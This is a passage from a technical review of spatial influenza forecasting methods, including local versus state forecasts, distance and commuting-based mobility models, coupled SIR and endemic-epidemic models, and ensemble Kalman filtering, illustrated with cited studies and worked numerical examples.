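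The version with equal mixing also did worst at forecasting each age group's total cases for the season, and a simple forecast based on the sizes of the past four seasons beat it. The advantage of fine groups in Berlin may therefore have come mostly from giving each group its own level and seasonal pattern, and less from modeling how infection moved between them. The ranking might change with more seasons, since the version with adjusted mixing had fitted the four training seasons best.

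### Local forecasts against state forecasts

A hospital in Houston that has only a forecast for Texas must assume that Houston will follow the rest of the state. Kim, Pasco and colleagues (2026), in *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States*, measured how much this assumption reduces accuracy. They forecast the share of emergency department visits due to flu in 173 health service areas, each with more than 250,000 people. A health service area is usually a group of counties that share hospitals. They used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees.

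For each area, the researchers compared a forecast made from the area's own figures with the forecast for its state, and scored both against what happened in the area. They trained a single model on data from all the areas and states, so even the local forecasts drew on data from elsewhere. The comparison therefore tests the value of local observations, not how well a model trained only on local data would perform.

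The results below cover three seasons, 2022–23 to 2024–25. The reduction in weighted interval score (WIS) is the average of the reductions in the individual areas.

| Weeks ahead | WIS, local | WIS, state | Average reduction | Areas where local was better | 95% interval coverage, local | 95% interval coverage, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.567 | 39.2% | 98.8% | 91% | 59% |
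| 2 | 0.525 | 0.692 | 19.6% | 90.8% | 83% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.821 | 11.4% | 78.6% | 78% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.852 | 0.929 | 6.5% | 69.4% | 72% | 58% |

The advantage shrinks quickly at longer forecast ranges. For single best guesses four weeks ahead, the local forecast was better in only 53% of the areas, and its average error was 3% lower.

A likely reason is that the state forecast starts from the wrong level. If flu accounts for 6% of visits in Houston and 4% in Texas, a state forecast of slightly more than 4% for next week will be badly wrong for Houston even if it gets the trend right. Further ahead, the starting level matters less because the trend is so uncertain. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a baseline model that forecasts no change. That baseline cannot predict the course of a local epidemic, so its advantage at the local level must come from using local figures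 for the current level and the usual amount of variation.

An official could get some of the same benefit by taking the latest local figure and applying the state's forecast growth rate. Kim and colleagues note that their comparison omits this option. The 39% gain is therefore measured against an unchanged state forecast, and would probably be much smaller against a sensibly adjusted one.

Local forecasts helped most in areas with a small share of their state's population, especially urban ones, and in states with many metropolitan areas. A statistical model of the gains projected the largest benefits for California, Texas and parts of the Southeast. This pattern makes sense if state forecasts lose accuracy by averaging over dissimilar places. An area with most of its state's people largely determines the state figure, while a smaller one can follow a very different course. In 2023–24, flu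 peaked nine weeks earlier around Des Moines than in Iowa as a whole. Some areas' peaks were higher or lower than their state's by a factor of up to 2.8.

Smaller areas differed more from their states, but part of that difference was noise, so Kim and colleagues excluded areas with fewer than 250,000 people. Their study therefore provides little evidence about how small an area must be before state data become more useful than local data for forecasting. They cite White and León, who found larger forecast errors in places with smaller populations, but also note that FluSight evaluations show no simple relationship between a state's population and the accuracy of its forecasts.

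## Links between places based on distance and population

Dante does not account for which states are near each other, so it leaves out useful information if infection passes more easily between places that are close together or have many people. A metapopulation model can use this information, but the modeler needs a rule for calculating a mobility matrix from a map and a list of populations.

### Power-law, gravity and radiation models

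The simplest rule uses only distance. With a power-law kernel, the strength of the link between places i and j is

d<sub>ij</sub><sup>−γ</sup>

where d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between them. If γ is 2, a place ten times as far away has a link 100 times weaker. The rule assumes that doubling the distance always weakens the link by the same factor, whether from 10 km to 20 or from 1,000 km to 2,000. (The formula gives an infinitely strong link at zero distance, so modelers often add a constant to d.)

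A power law falls steeply at first but never reaches zero, so it allows occasional infections over long distances. In *Power-law models for infectious disease spread*, Meyer and Held (2014) compared it with a bell-shaped curve on 635 cases of meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection, in Germany. The power law fitted the data clearly better. Under the power law, the risk from a patient 100 km away was about 1/2,200 of the risk from one next door, compared with less than a hundred-millionth under the bell curve.

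The gravity model adds population. The flow between two places is

T<sub>ij</sub> = k N<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup> N<sub>j</sub><sup>b</sup> / d<sub>ij</sub><sup>γ</sup>

where N is population and the modeler estimates k, a, b and γ from data. It assumes that the flow depends only on the two places themselves, so a large city halfway between them makes no difference.

In the radiation model, a city in between does matter. The model imagines that jobs are proportional to population and that people take the nearest job that is better than any they could get at home. The number who commute from i to j is then

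T<sub>ij</sub> = T<sub>i</sub> × N<sub>i</sub>N<sub>j</sub> / [(N<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>ij</sub>)(N<sub>i</sub> + N<sub>j</sub> + s<sub>ij</sub>)]

where T<sub>i</sub> is the number of commuters who leave i, and s<sub>ij</sub> is the number of people who live closer to i than j does, not counting i itself. There are no exponents to estimate, and distance matters only through the number of people who live nearer.

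Suppose a home city has 10 million people, a city of 5 million lies 200 km away, and a city of 20 million lies 400 km away. The radiation model predicts that 10 × 20 / (15 × 35), or 38%, of the home city's commuters travel to the farther city. Adding another city of 20 million at 300 km would lower that share to 10%, but wouldn't change the gravity model's flow to the farther city. Doubling every distance would leave the radiation model's flows unchanged and divide the gravity model's by 2<sup>γ</sup>.

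### How flu spreads between US cities

These rules can help only if flu's spread depends on distance. Charu, Zeger and colleagues (2017), in *Human mobility and the spatial transmission of influenza in the United States*, used medical insurance claims to estimate when flu took off in each of 310 cities in eight seasons from 2002–03 to 2009–10, though in mild seasons they could date it in only 135. Flu took between five and eleven weeks to take off across the middle 90% of cities. Seven of the eight epidemics probably began in the South. In six of the eight seasons, flu tended to take off at similar times in nearby cities, and this similarity faded with distance up to about 1,500 to 2,000 km.

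They then fitted a gravity-type model to seven of the seasons. The risk that flu takes off next in city j is proportional to

N<sub>j</sub><sup>μ</sup> × Σ<sub>i</sub> d<sub>ij</sub><sup>−γ</sup> / (Σ<sub>k</sub> d<sub>jk</sub><sup>−γ</sup>)<sup>ε</sup> + ρ

The first sum covers the cities where flu has already taken off, and the second covers every city except the one in question. If ε is 1, the fraction is the share of a city's neighbors that already have flu, with nearer neighbors counting for more. Estimates of ε were generally close to 1. The constant ρ allows for infections from elsewhere.

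The distance exponent γ ranged only from 2.1 to 2.7, with a median of 2.2. At the median, an infected city 100 km away poses about 158 times the risk of one 1,000 km away. Population mattered much less. Its exponent μ had a median of 0.28, so a city with ten times as many people faces about 1.9 times the risk. Distance fitted the data better than commuter counts in all but one of the seven seasons.

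Flu sometimes jumped much further. Charu and colleagues looked for cities where flu took off even though the nearest infected city was far away, allowing for how remote each city was. They counted the most extreme 1% of cases as jumps, which meant an excess distance of more than about 940 km. They found one to five jumps per season, though the number depends on the cutoff, which is arbitrary. Most jumps came early in the epidemic, and about 55% were followed within two weeks by more flu in surrounding areas.

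The steady exponent is somewhat encouraging for forecasting, but a distance rule cannot predict where the next jump will land, and a jump can start a new center of spread. The steep decay also suggests that direct links between areas as large as the HHS regions should be weak, since most of their people live many hundreds of kilometers apart. The model estimates which city will be next but not when, so it cannot produce a forecast. A separate test is needed to show whether distance improves forecasts.

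### A coupled SIR model

Ben-Nun, Riley and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting national and regional influenza-like illness for the USA*, ran such a test in the FluSight challenge. They gave each of the ten HHS regions its own SIR model and linked the regions with this mobility matrix:

m<sub>ij</sub> = N<sub>j</sub> κ(r<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> N<sub>k</sub> κ(r<sub>ik</sub>), with κ(r) = 1 / (1 + (r/s)<sup>γ</sup>)

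Here r is the distance between two regions' centers of population. The kernel κ is 1 at zero distance and ½ at distance s, and it behaves like a power law at much longer distances. Dividing by the sum makes each row of the matrix add up to 1.

Suppose s is 200 km and γ is 2. Here is the row for the home city from the earlier example, now called A:

| Place | Population (millions) | Distance from A | κ | Population × κ | Weight |
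|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 km | 1 | 10 | 0.61 |
| B | 5 | 200 km | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 20 | 400 km | 0.2 | 4 | 0.24 |

C gets more weight than B because its larger population more than makes up for its greater distance. If γ were 4, C's weight would fall to 0.09 and A's would rise to 0.73. As γ grows without limit, links between places further apart than s disappear, and each place has its own ordinary SIR model.

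The force of infection is the rate at which a susceptible person catches the disease. In the simplest coupled model it is β times a weighted average of the infectious share in each place. The version that Ben-Nun and colleagues used also accounts for visitors:

λ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> β<sub>j</sub> m<sub>ij</sub> × (Σ<sub>l</sub> m<sub>lj</sub>I<sub>l</sub>) / (Σ<sub>l</sub> m<sub>lj</sub>N<sub>l</sub>)

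The formula is easiest to follow if m<sub>ij</sub> means the share of their contacts that people from i have in j. The fraction is then the share of everyone present in j, residents and visitors alike, who are infectious. People can catch flu from others in their own region, from visitors, or while traveling.

Suppose A, B and C lie on a straight line, β is the same everywhere, and 1% of C's residents are infectious but nobody in A or B is. The simple weighted average gives A's residents an exposure of 0.24 × 1%, or 0.24%. The full formula gives 0.36%, of which 0.19 percentage points come from A's residents visiting C, 0.11 from C's residents visiting A, and 0.06 from residents of A and C meeting in B.

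### Thirty-two variants

Ben-Nun and colleagues built 32 variants of the model. Transmission could depend on humidity, on school vacations, on both or on neither, which gives four versions of each combination in this table:

| Use of past seasons | Uncoupled variants | Coupled variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Parameters pulled toward those of the most similar past season | 4 | – |
| The same, with a weaker pull | 4 | – |
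| Future weeks filled in with historical data | 4 | 4 |
| The same, with a tenth of the weight | 4 | 4 |

The researchers filled in future weeks with the historical average, shifted up or down to match the latest observation. From early February, they used the most similar past season instead. They then fitted the model to both the real observations and these filled-in values, giving the filled-in values less weight.

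In the live 2016–17 season, the team reviewed the variants each week and chose one forecast by hand for each region and for the nation. They ranked 13th of 29 teams overall and did best on peak timing (5th) and ILI one week ahead (6th). Ben-Nun, Riley and colleagues (2018) reported in *National and Regional Influenza-Like-Illness Forecasts for the USA*, an earlier version of the study, that their average error for the nation was 0.36 percentage points one week ahead and 0.68 four weeks ahead, compared with 0.48 for forecasting the average of past seasons.

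The coupled variants were not ready when the season began. Those with filled-in data became available in mid-December and those without in early March. The team's forecasts were much too high early on and improved later, which Ben-Nun and colleagues present as evidence for coupling. But they report that the forecasts stayed too high through the first week of January, about three weeks after the first coupled variants arrived. Another likely cause of the early errors is that the models projected exponential growth at a time of year when ILI normally rises slowly.

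The retrospective comparison is better evidence. After the season, the team ran all the variants on 2016–17, using only the data available at each date, and on the seasons back to 2010–11. For national ILI one, two, three and four weeks ahead, the coupled variants scored better than the uncoupled ones, both in 2016–17 and on average over all seven seasons. They also scored better in each of the ten regions over the seven seasons. The coupled variants without historical data did best on average for onset, peak week and peak intensity, although from January onward some uncoupled variants with filled-in data forecast peak intensity better.

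In 2016–17, filling in future weeks made the coupled variants' short-term forecasts more accurate and gave them the correct onset and peak weeks from the start of the challenge. That season was close to the historical average until January and peaked in the same week as the average season. Over the seven seasons, though, the coupled variants forecast ILI better without the filled-in data.

Part of the reason may be that they set the weight to the correlation between the season so far and the historical data for the same weeks. Correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, regardless of their height. A season with twice the usual ILI every week would correlate perfectly with the average season, so the filled-in data would get full weight even though they were badly wrong. A hierarchical model would instead set the weight by how much past seasons had differed from one another.

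### Did the links improve the forecasts?

The coupled and uncoupled variants differed in how the team fitted them, as well as in the links between regions. The team fitted the uncoupled model to each region separately, or fitted a single SIR curve to the national figures. They fitted the coupled model to all ten regions at once and chose its parameters to match the national curve.

Most of those parameters were still specific to one region. The coupled model could therefore add up ten curves with different heights and start dates, which can produce a much wider range of national curves than one SIR model. It might have made better national forecasts for that reason, even if no infection had passed between regions.

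The regional fits support this suspicion. Ben-Nun and colleagues found that the coupled model fitted Region 8, which includes Montana, and to a lesser extent Region 1 (New England) in a way that reduced the national error but matched those regions' own data poorly. They rarely submitted its forecasts for either region. When they kept the links but fitted the coupled model to the regional data instead, the results were less accurate, so fitting the national curve improved accuracy in a way that the links alone did not.

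The coupled variants did better on average in every region, although nobody had tuned them to the regional curves. The model may have captured real spread of infection between regions. Alternatively, the national curve, which is much less noisy, may have kept the regional forecasts from following random jumps. That would be a statistical gain, like the one from partial pooling, and would not depend on the distances being right.

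The team could have tested this by setting γ very high, which removes the links but keeps the joint fit to the national curve, or by shuffling the distances between regions. The comparison also used the improper multibin score, though it is hard to see why that would favor the coupled variants so consistently.

### Regression on neighboring cases

A regression can link places without simulating an epidemic. In an endemic–epidemic model, the expected number of cases in district i this week is the sum of three terms:

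expected cases = ν<sub>i,t</sub>e<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i,t</sub>Y<sub>i,t−1</sub> + φ<sub>i,t</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> w<sub>ji</sub>Y<sub>j,t−1</sub>

The first term, the endemic term, covers cases that last week's counts do not explain. It depends on the district's share of the population, e, and on the time of year. The second term depends on the district's own cases last week, Y<sub>i,t−1</sub>, and the third on last week's cases elsewhere. The model does not track how many people are still susceptible, so a forecast peaks mainly because ν, λ and φ follow a seasonal pattern learned from earlier years. Held and colleagues used a model of this type to forecast norovirus in Berlin.

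In earlier versions, infection could pass only between adjacent districts within a week. Meyer and Held replaced this with a power law:

w<sub>ji</sub> = o<sub>ji</sub><sup>−d</sup>

Here o<sub>ji</sub> is the smallest number of borders a traveler must cross to get from j to i, and d is the decay exponent. They counted borders because distances in kilometers between district centers would give a small neighbor a stronger link than a large one, even if the large one shares a longer border. They then scaled the weights so that each district's links to the others add up to 1.

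They estimated the exponent d at 1.80 from flu cases in 140 districts of southern Germany from 2001 to 2008. A district two borders away therefore has 29% of the weight of an adjacent one, and a district three borders away has 14%. When they estimated a separate weight for each number of borders, without assuming any formula, the weights fell close to the same curve. An earlier study that tracked banknotes in the United States found that short-term travel declines with distance, with an exponent of 1.59, though it measured distance in kilometers, not borders.

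Bracher and Held (2019), in *Endemic-epidemic models with discrete-time serial interval distributions for infectious disease prediction*, describe a later form that combines a district's own cases and those of other districts in one term, with weights (o + 1)<sup>−ρ</sup>. Before scaling, the district's own cases have a weight of 1 and cases in adjacent districts have a weight of 2<sup>−ρ</sup>. *Incorporating social contact data in spatio-temporal models for infectious disease spread* (2015) notes that such a model becomes a gravity model if the strength of the epidemic term also depends on population. *An endemic–epidemic beta model for time series of infectious disease proportions* applies a version for percentages, such as ILI, to US flu activity, with power-law links between regions.

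### Forecasts with and without neighbors

Meyer and Held tested the weights by forecasting every district one week ahead for two years, which gave 14,560 forecasts. They scored the forecasts with the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed, and the ranked probability score (RPS). Lower is better for both. The RPS, like the WIS, depends on how far the forecast was from the outcome.

| Links to | Logarithmic score | RPS |
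|---|---|---|
| Adjacent districts only | 0.5511 | 0.4194 |
| All districts equally | 0.5484 | 0.4215 |
| All districts, by power law | 0.5448 | 0.4168 |

This comparison comes much closer to isolating the value of distance than the coupled SIR comparison does, because only the weights differ. The power law did best on both scores, but its advantage over adjacent-district weights amounts to giving the actual outcome about 0.6% more probability. The difference was highly significant on the logarithmic score (p = 0.0001) but not on the RPS (p = 0.19). The logarithmic score result may be less certain than it looks, because the forecasts covered only two years and neighboring districts' errors were probably correlated.

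Equal weights, which ignore distance, achieved over 40% of the power law's gain on the logarithmic score. Part of the benefit of including more distant districts may therefore have come from capturing the overall level of flu.

Adding population barely improved the forecasts, although there was strong evidence that larger districts import more infections from elsewhere. The estimated exponent was 0.76, so ten times the population means almost six times the imports. The logarithmic score improved only from 0.5448 to 0.5447. The model already had a separate constant for each district's imports, partially pooled across districts, and these constants had probably absorbed most of the effect.

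All of these versions use neighbors in some way. To compare them with a version that doesn't, Meyer and Held simulated the whole 2008 flu wave, starting from the 18 cases reported in the last week of 2007. They scored the forecasts of each week's total across all districts and of each district's total over 20 weeks. Their second score, the Dawid–Sebastiani score (DSS), is (y − μ)²/σ² + log σ², where y is the outcome and μ and σ² are the forecast's mean and variance. Lower scores are again better.

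| Model | RPS, weekly totals | RPS, district totals | DSS, weekly totals | DSS, district totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endemic term only | 149.8 | 15.4 | 27.0 | 7.85 |
| + the district's own cases | 112.2 | 15.0 | 31.4 | 7.59 |
| + adjacent districts | 108.6 | 15.6 | 26.5 | 7.51 |
| + all districts, by power law | 110.2 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 7.36 |
| + population | 111.9 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 7.24 |

Including neighbors made little difference to the RPS. Adding adjacent districts improved the score by about 3% for weekly totals but worsened it by about 4% for district totals. The power law improved both scores by about 2% compared with the model without neighbors. By far the largest gain for weekly totals came from using each district's own recent cases.

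The benefit is much larger when measured by the DSS for weekly totals, and a likely reason is that the power-law models gave the widest range of outcomes. These results all come from a single wave, in 2008, which grew at least two weeks earlier than those of previous seasons in the data. None of the models predicted that, and the DSS severely penalizes confident wrong forecasts. Without the population effect, the power-law model's 95% interval for the total number of cases ran from 3,126 to 10,808, and the actual number was 5,781. However, a forecaster could also widen the intervals without any data from neighbors.

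Cases in neighboring districts may also have supplied information that the district's own records could have provided. The model used only the previous week's local count, which is mostly noise in a small district. Nearby cases help smooth out that noise, but older local counts would too. Bracher and Held found that using several past weeks considerably improved forecasts of viral gastroenteritis in Berlin's 12 districts. A fairer test would compare models with and without neighbors' cases after giving both several weeks of local data.

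Links offer a different advantage when a disease is new, because a model without them has no data to fit in a place until the first case there. *Trade-offs between individual and ensemble forecasts of an emerging infectious disease* compares models of the Zika epidemic in Colombia with and without travel between the country's departments. The researchers began scoring the models with travel at the first case anywhere in Colombia, but began scoring the others in each department only after its own first case. The models with travel generally scored well early on, partly because there were few cases to forecast. As more departments reported cases, the models without travel became more accurate. Around the peak, those models forecast somewhat too few cases, while the models with travel forecast somewhat too many.

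## Links between places based on commuting and travel

Distance and population can only approximate how much people travel. For commuting, a forecaster can use counts instead, because the US Census Bureau publishes how many people live in one county and work in another. *Forecasting the spatial transmission of influenza in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and colleagues, 2018) used these counts in a metapopulation model of flu because real-time data on people's movements were hard to get.

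### People grouped by home and workplace

The model puts people who live in Maryland and work in Virginia in one group, people who live and work in Maryland in another, and so on for every pair of states. By day, each group mixes with everyone who is in the state where its members work. At night, its members go home and mix with everyone who lives there. Pei (2023), in *Modeling spatial transmission of infectious diseases*, gives the daytime equations for people who live in k and work in n:

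dS<sub>kn</sub>/dt = (N<sub>kn</sub> − S<sub>kn</sub> − I<sub>kn</sub>)/L − β<sub>n</sub>S<sub>kn</sub>I<sub>n</sub>/N<sub>n</sub> − θ(S<sub>kn</sub>/N<sub>n</sub>) Σ<sub>m≠n</sub> C<sub>nm</sub> + θ(N<sub>kn</sub>/N<sub>n</sub>) Σ<sub>m≠n</sub> C<sub>nm</sub>S<sub>m</sub>/N<sub>m</sub>

dI<sub>kn</sub>/dt = β<sub>n</sub>S<sub>kn</sub>I<sub>n</sub>/N<sub>n</sub> − I<sub>kn</sub>/D − θ(I<sub>kn</sub>/N<sub>n</sub>) Σ<sub>m≠n</sub> C<sub>nm</sub> + θ(N<sub>kn</sub>/N<sub>n</sub>) Σ<sub>m≠n</sub> C<sub>nm</sub>I<sub>m</sub>/N<sub>m</sub>

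- S<sub>kn</sub>, I<sub>kn</sub> and N<sub>kn</sub> are the numbers of susceptible people, infectious people and all people in the group.
- S<sub>n</sub>, I<sub>n</sub> and N<sub>n</sub> are the same numbers for everyone who is in n during the day, wherever they live.
- β<sub>n</sub> is the transmission rate in n.
- D is the average length of an infection, and L is the average time before a recovered person loses immunity.
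- C<sub>nm</sub> is the number of commuters between n and m, averaged over the two directions.
- θ sets the number of other trips, such as vacations and business travel, as a fraction of C<sub>nm</sub>.

The first two terms of each equation form an ordinary SIR model in which immunity wears off. The terms with θ move people out of n and replace them with the same number from elsewhere, so populations stay constant.

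*Forecasting influenza in Europe and globally* (Kramer, 2020) gives the night-time equations for a European version of the model. They have the same form as the daytime equations, but people mix in their home k, so the infection rate depends on β<sub>k</sub> and on everyone who lives in k. The model treats day as 8 hours and night as 16.

Suppose two large states, A and B, each send 20,000 commuters to the other, and commuters spend a third of the day at work. In B, 1% of residents are infectious; in A, none are. Let β be 0.5 per day and let 60% of people be susceptible. Each day, about 20,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.01 × ⅓ = 20 of A's commuters catch flu at work in B and take it home. The 200 infectious commuters from B infect about another 20 people a day in A.

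The model also includes occasional travelers. Perini, Yamana and colleagues (2025) use the same scheme in *Modelling COVID-19 in the North American region* and explain that a θ of 0.15 means 15 such travelers for every 100 commuters. That would be 3,000 a day from B to A, 30 of them infectious. Occasional trips are far fewer than commuting trips but bring in almost as much infection, because these travelers never return home in the model.

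Transmission also depends on humidity, because flu viruses survive better in dry air. Pei, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing respiratory virus surveillance networks using uncertainty propagation*, give the formula as

β<sub>n</sub> = [R<sub>min</sub> + (R<sub>max</sub> − R<sub>min</sub>)e<sup>−180q</sup>] / D

where q is the weight of water vapor as a share of the weight of the air. The part in square brackets is the number of people one patient would infect if everyone were susceptible. If R<sub>min</sub> is 1.4 and R<sub>max</sub> is 2.4, that number is about 2.0 on a dry winter day with 3 grams of vapor per kilogram of air, and 1.5 on a humid day with 12 grams. The number 180 comes from laboratory experiments on how long the virus survives. For q, Pei, Teng and colleagues used each state's average for the day of the year, so the model needs no weather forecast but also cannot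 respond to an unusually dry winter.

### Correcting the model with each week's data

Nobody knows how many people in each state are susceptible in October, or exactly how fast this year's virus spreads. The model has to learn these things from the data as they arrive. It does so with the ensemble adjustment Kalman filter, a data assimilation method that weather forecasters also use. Kramer, Pei and Shaman (2020), in *Forecasting influenza in Europe using a metapopulation model*, describe the steps:

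1. Start 300 copies of the model with different values. In one copy 40% of people might be susceptible and in another 90%, and infections might last anywhere from two to seven days.
2. Run every copy forward one week.
3. Multiply the variance between the copies by 1.05. Without this, the copies can become so similar that the filter stops responding to new data.
4. Take one place's reported figure and move every copy's figure for that place toward it.
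5. Adjust everything else in each copy, including infections in other places and parameters such as D, according to how it varied with that place's figure across the copies.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other place that has reported.
7. Return to step 2 when the next week's data arrive.

To make a forecast, the researchers run the corrected copies to the end of the season without further data. The spread between the copies gives the uncertainty.

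In step 4, the average of the copies moves by

V/(V + R) × (reported figure − average)

where V is the variance between the copies and R is the error variance of the reported figure. Suppose the copies average 100 cases in state A with a variance of 400, and A reports 140 with an error variance of 400. The weight is 400/800, or one half, so the average moves to 120. The weight has the same form as w in partial pooling, with the model's own prediction in place of the average of all states.

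The variance falls from 400 to 200, because the filter also pulls the copies closer together. A copy that had 130 cases moves to 141, and one that had 80 moves to 106.

Now take a neighboring state, B, that has reported nothing. If the covariance between the two states' cases across the copies is 200, B's average moves by 200/400 times A's change, which is ½ × 20 = 10. A third state, C, whose cases do not vary with A's at all, stays where it was:

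| State | Reported | Average before | Average after | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 100 | 120 | 400 | 200 |
| B | nothing | 60 | 70 | 400 | 350 |
| C | nothing | 60 | 60 | 400 | 400 |

Flu levels in A and B covary across the copies partly because of the travel links. In copies where A has a lot of flu, more infected people have traveled to B, so B tends to have more flu too. When A's report shows that the copies with more flu in A were closer to the truth, the filter raises its estimate for B as well.

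Shared parameters also create covariance between states. D and L are completely pooled, meaning they are the same in every state, so a copy with longer infections will have more cases everywhere. A high figure from A will then raise the estimate of D and, with it, the forecasts for states that exchange no commuters with A. With only 300 copies, two unrelated states will also have a correlation of around 0.06 by chance, so the filter makes some small, spurious adjustments.

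Researchers have to choose R, the variance they assume for the error in each state's figures, and this determines how much weight the model gives those figures. Kramer and colleagues set R to 100,000 plus a tenth of the square of the average case count over the latest three weeks. For an average of 2,000 cases, this gives a standard deviation of about 700. Pei, Teng and colleagues found that the error in a state's figures depends mostly on how many laboratory tests the state has done. A state with few tests should therefore have a high R and little influence on its neighbors.

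### Forecasting a state without its own data

Pei, Teng and colleagues simplified the model by treating commuting and other travel as a single flow, and applied it to nine flu seasons in 35 states. To test how much information the model shares between states, they withheld one state's data at a time and forecast that state from the other 34. The error in forecasts one to four weeks ahead was not much larger than when the model had the state's own data.

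A state's figures mostly reduced uncertainty about that state, but also about some adjacent states and some that exchanged many commuters with it, as expected if the links matter. But flu rises at similar times across the country, so a simple average of the other 34 states might also have estimated a state's missing figures fairly well. A comparison with such an average would show how much the commuter table contributed.

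The researchers also looked for the best set of states to collect data from if only some could provide it. Choosing the states with the most commuters worked less well than choosing states whose populations are large relative to their neighbors'. Washington, for example, ranks 25th of the 35 states by commuters but third by relative population. States with many commuters tend to be close together, so their data are largely redundant. For a forecaster using data from other places, a few widely spaced centers may be more useful than a cluster of closely linked ones.

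### The 35-state test

Pei and colleagues tested the full model on data from the US military's health system in the same 35 states, using ILI+ as their measure of flu. They report that the model predicted the week of onset accurately up to six weeks ahead, and that it forecast onset, peak week and peak intensity more accurately than isolated models.

Columbia Mailman School's *Flu Forecasting System Tracks Geographic Spread of Disease* compares the system with its previous version, presumably the isolated model, over the five seasons from 2008–09 to 2012–13. Accuracy improved by 35% for onset, 31% for peak timing and 13% for peak intensity. A test on counties in Virginia found similar gains.

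These improvements are larger than most in this field, but they are relative. If accuracy means the share of forecasts that were close enough, a 35% gain could be a rise from 20% to 27% or from 40% to 54%. The test was also retrospective and covered only five winters, one of which included the 2009 pandemic.

Like the coupled SIR comparison, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the commuting links, because the metapopulation model also uses the other states' current data and estimates some parameters from all states together. Running the same model with a shuffled commuter table, in which Maryland's links went to Oregon, would show how much of the gain came from commuting.

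### Why onset should gain most

Before flu takes off in a state, the state's data are nearly flat, so a model that uses only those data cannot learn even the early growth rate. Pei illustrates this with a local model whose data contain no signal in the weeks before onset.

An isolated model also cannot predict when the first infections will arrive, so the modeler has to make up a schedule for them. In the isolated models that Kramer and colleagues used for comparison, one new case appeared in each country every ten days, regardless of how much flu there was in neighboring countries. In a linked model, the number of infected arrivals rises when flu rises in the places travelers come from.

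Once local cases are growing, the state's own data show how fast, so links to other states improve the forecast less. Peak intensity depends heavily on how many people in the state are still susceptible, which other states' data can indicate only indirectly. This is consistent with the reported gains, which are smallest for intensity. The gain for peak timing is nearly as large as for onset, probably because a model that predicts a late onset will tend to predict a late peak too.

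However, a mechanistic model without travel is a weak baseline for predicting onset. In the comparison by Kandula and colleagues, forecasts based on past seasons predicted onset clearly better than such a model. Forecasts based on a single state's past winters might have achieved some of the improvement that Pei and colleagues got by including commuting.

### Do commuters carry flu between places?

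The model uses commuter tables to represent all relevant travel, which is a common compromise. Danon, Ford and colleagues (2011), in *Networks and the Epidemiology of Infectious Disease*, note that recorded contact networks usually cover a single route of transmission and rarely show how contacts change over time.

The most direct evidence for the assumption comes from France, where doctors have reported influenza-like illness by department since the 1980s. Charaudeau, Pakdaman and Boëlle (2014), in *Commuter Mobility and the Spread of Infectious Diseases*, compared 26 epidemics with census data on travel to work and school. Departments that exchanged many commuters tended to have high or low incidence at the same time, and this similarity was greatest one to three weeks before the national peak.

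They also measured whether pairs of departments with more commuters between them had more similar flu curves. The correlations were positive but small, at 0.069 for work and 0.060 for school. In simulated epidemics where half of all infections happened at work or school and people commuted exactly as in the census, the correlations were still only 0.106 and 0.121, so a low value is expected even if commuting matters a great deal. The main difficulty is isolating the effect of commuting, because departments with many commuters between them are also close together and share weather, shoppers and weekend visitors.

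Infection Control Today's *How flu viruses use transportation networks* describes a genetic study in which related H1N1 flu viruses followed commuting routes between U.S. states. The pattern was harder to detect for H3N2, which tends to cause more severe seasons. Bozick, one of the researchers, suggested that H3N2 spreads from coast to coast too fast for the influence of shorter commuting routes to be detected.

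Charu and colleagues found that flu spread between US cities in an especially localized way in two seasons dominated by H3N2, 2003–04 and 2005–06. This supports short trips as the main route of spread, but distance alone generally fitted their data better than commuter counts did. Commuter counts may work mainly because they reflect which places are close together.

Other studies link the spread of disease to air travel. Columbia Mailman School's *Study examines how last two respiratory pandemics rapidly spread through cities* describes research led by Pei, which found that air travel did more than commuting to spread both the 2009 flu and COVID-19 between US cities. *Mobility-informed metapopulation models predict the spatio-temporal spread of respiratory epidemics across scales* (2025) measured how closely air routes connect each state to Texas, where the 2024–25 flu season probably began.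 Flu tended to start later in states with weaker connections (rank correlation 0.48). Many of those states are also far from Texas by road, so this doesn't prove that air passengers brought the virus.

The term for occasional trips does not solve this problem, because it makes those trips proportional to commuting. Hardly anyone commutes from New York to Florida, so the model includes hardly any vacation travel there either. It would miss an outbreak that air passengers started in Florida until cases appeared in Florida's own data. The filter would then correct the model, so the omission should mostly hurt forecasts of onset, which the links are supposed to improve most.

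Work-based tables also leave out children, who spread flu readily. This omission probably matters less between states than within them. In France, 15% of workers commuted to another department, compared with 6.7% of schoolchildren. Even adults rarely commute across state lines. Perini and colleagues calculated that 1.84% of people in the United States, Canada and Mexico commute to another state or province.

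### Old tables and uneven reporting

Commuter tables are always somewhat out of date. Pei, Teng and colleagues used a 2009–2013 survey for seasons from 2008–09 to 2016–17, and assumed that patterns had changed little. Charaudeau and colleagues used the 1999 census for epidemics from 1985 to 2010. Using an old table seems reasonable for ordinary years, since the relative sizes of flows between states probably change slowly. A fixed table still misses changes within the year, such as those at Thanksgiving and Christmas, when offices close and families travel just as flu cases are starting to rise.

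The assumption fails when people suddenly stop going to work. For their COVID-19 model, Perini and colleagues took a commuting table from the mid-2010s and rescaled it every day using Google's data on workplace visits. This corrects the amount of commuting but keeps the same destinations.

The model also needs to know how much flu each state really has compared with the others, because infected people, not reported percentages, cross borders. Kramer shows what this requires. The share of the population with flu equals ILI+ multiplied by a scaling factor:

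γ = (probability of seeing a doctor for any reason) / (probability of seeing a doctor if infected with flu)

Suppose 5% of people see a doctor in a given week, and half of those with flu do. Then γ is 0.1, and an ILI+ of 2% means that 0.2% of the population has flu. If 5% of people in the next state also see a doctor, but only a quarter of those with flu do, γ there is 0.2, and the same ILI+ means that 0.4% have flu. A model that uses a γ of 0.1 for both states will underestimate by half the number of infections that spread from the second state to others.

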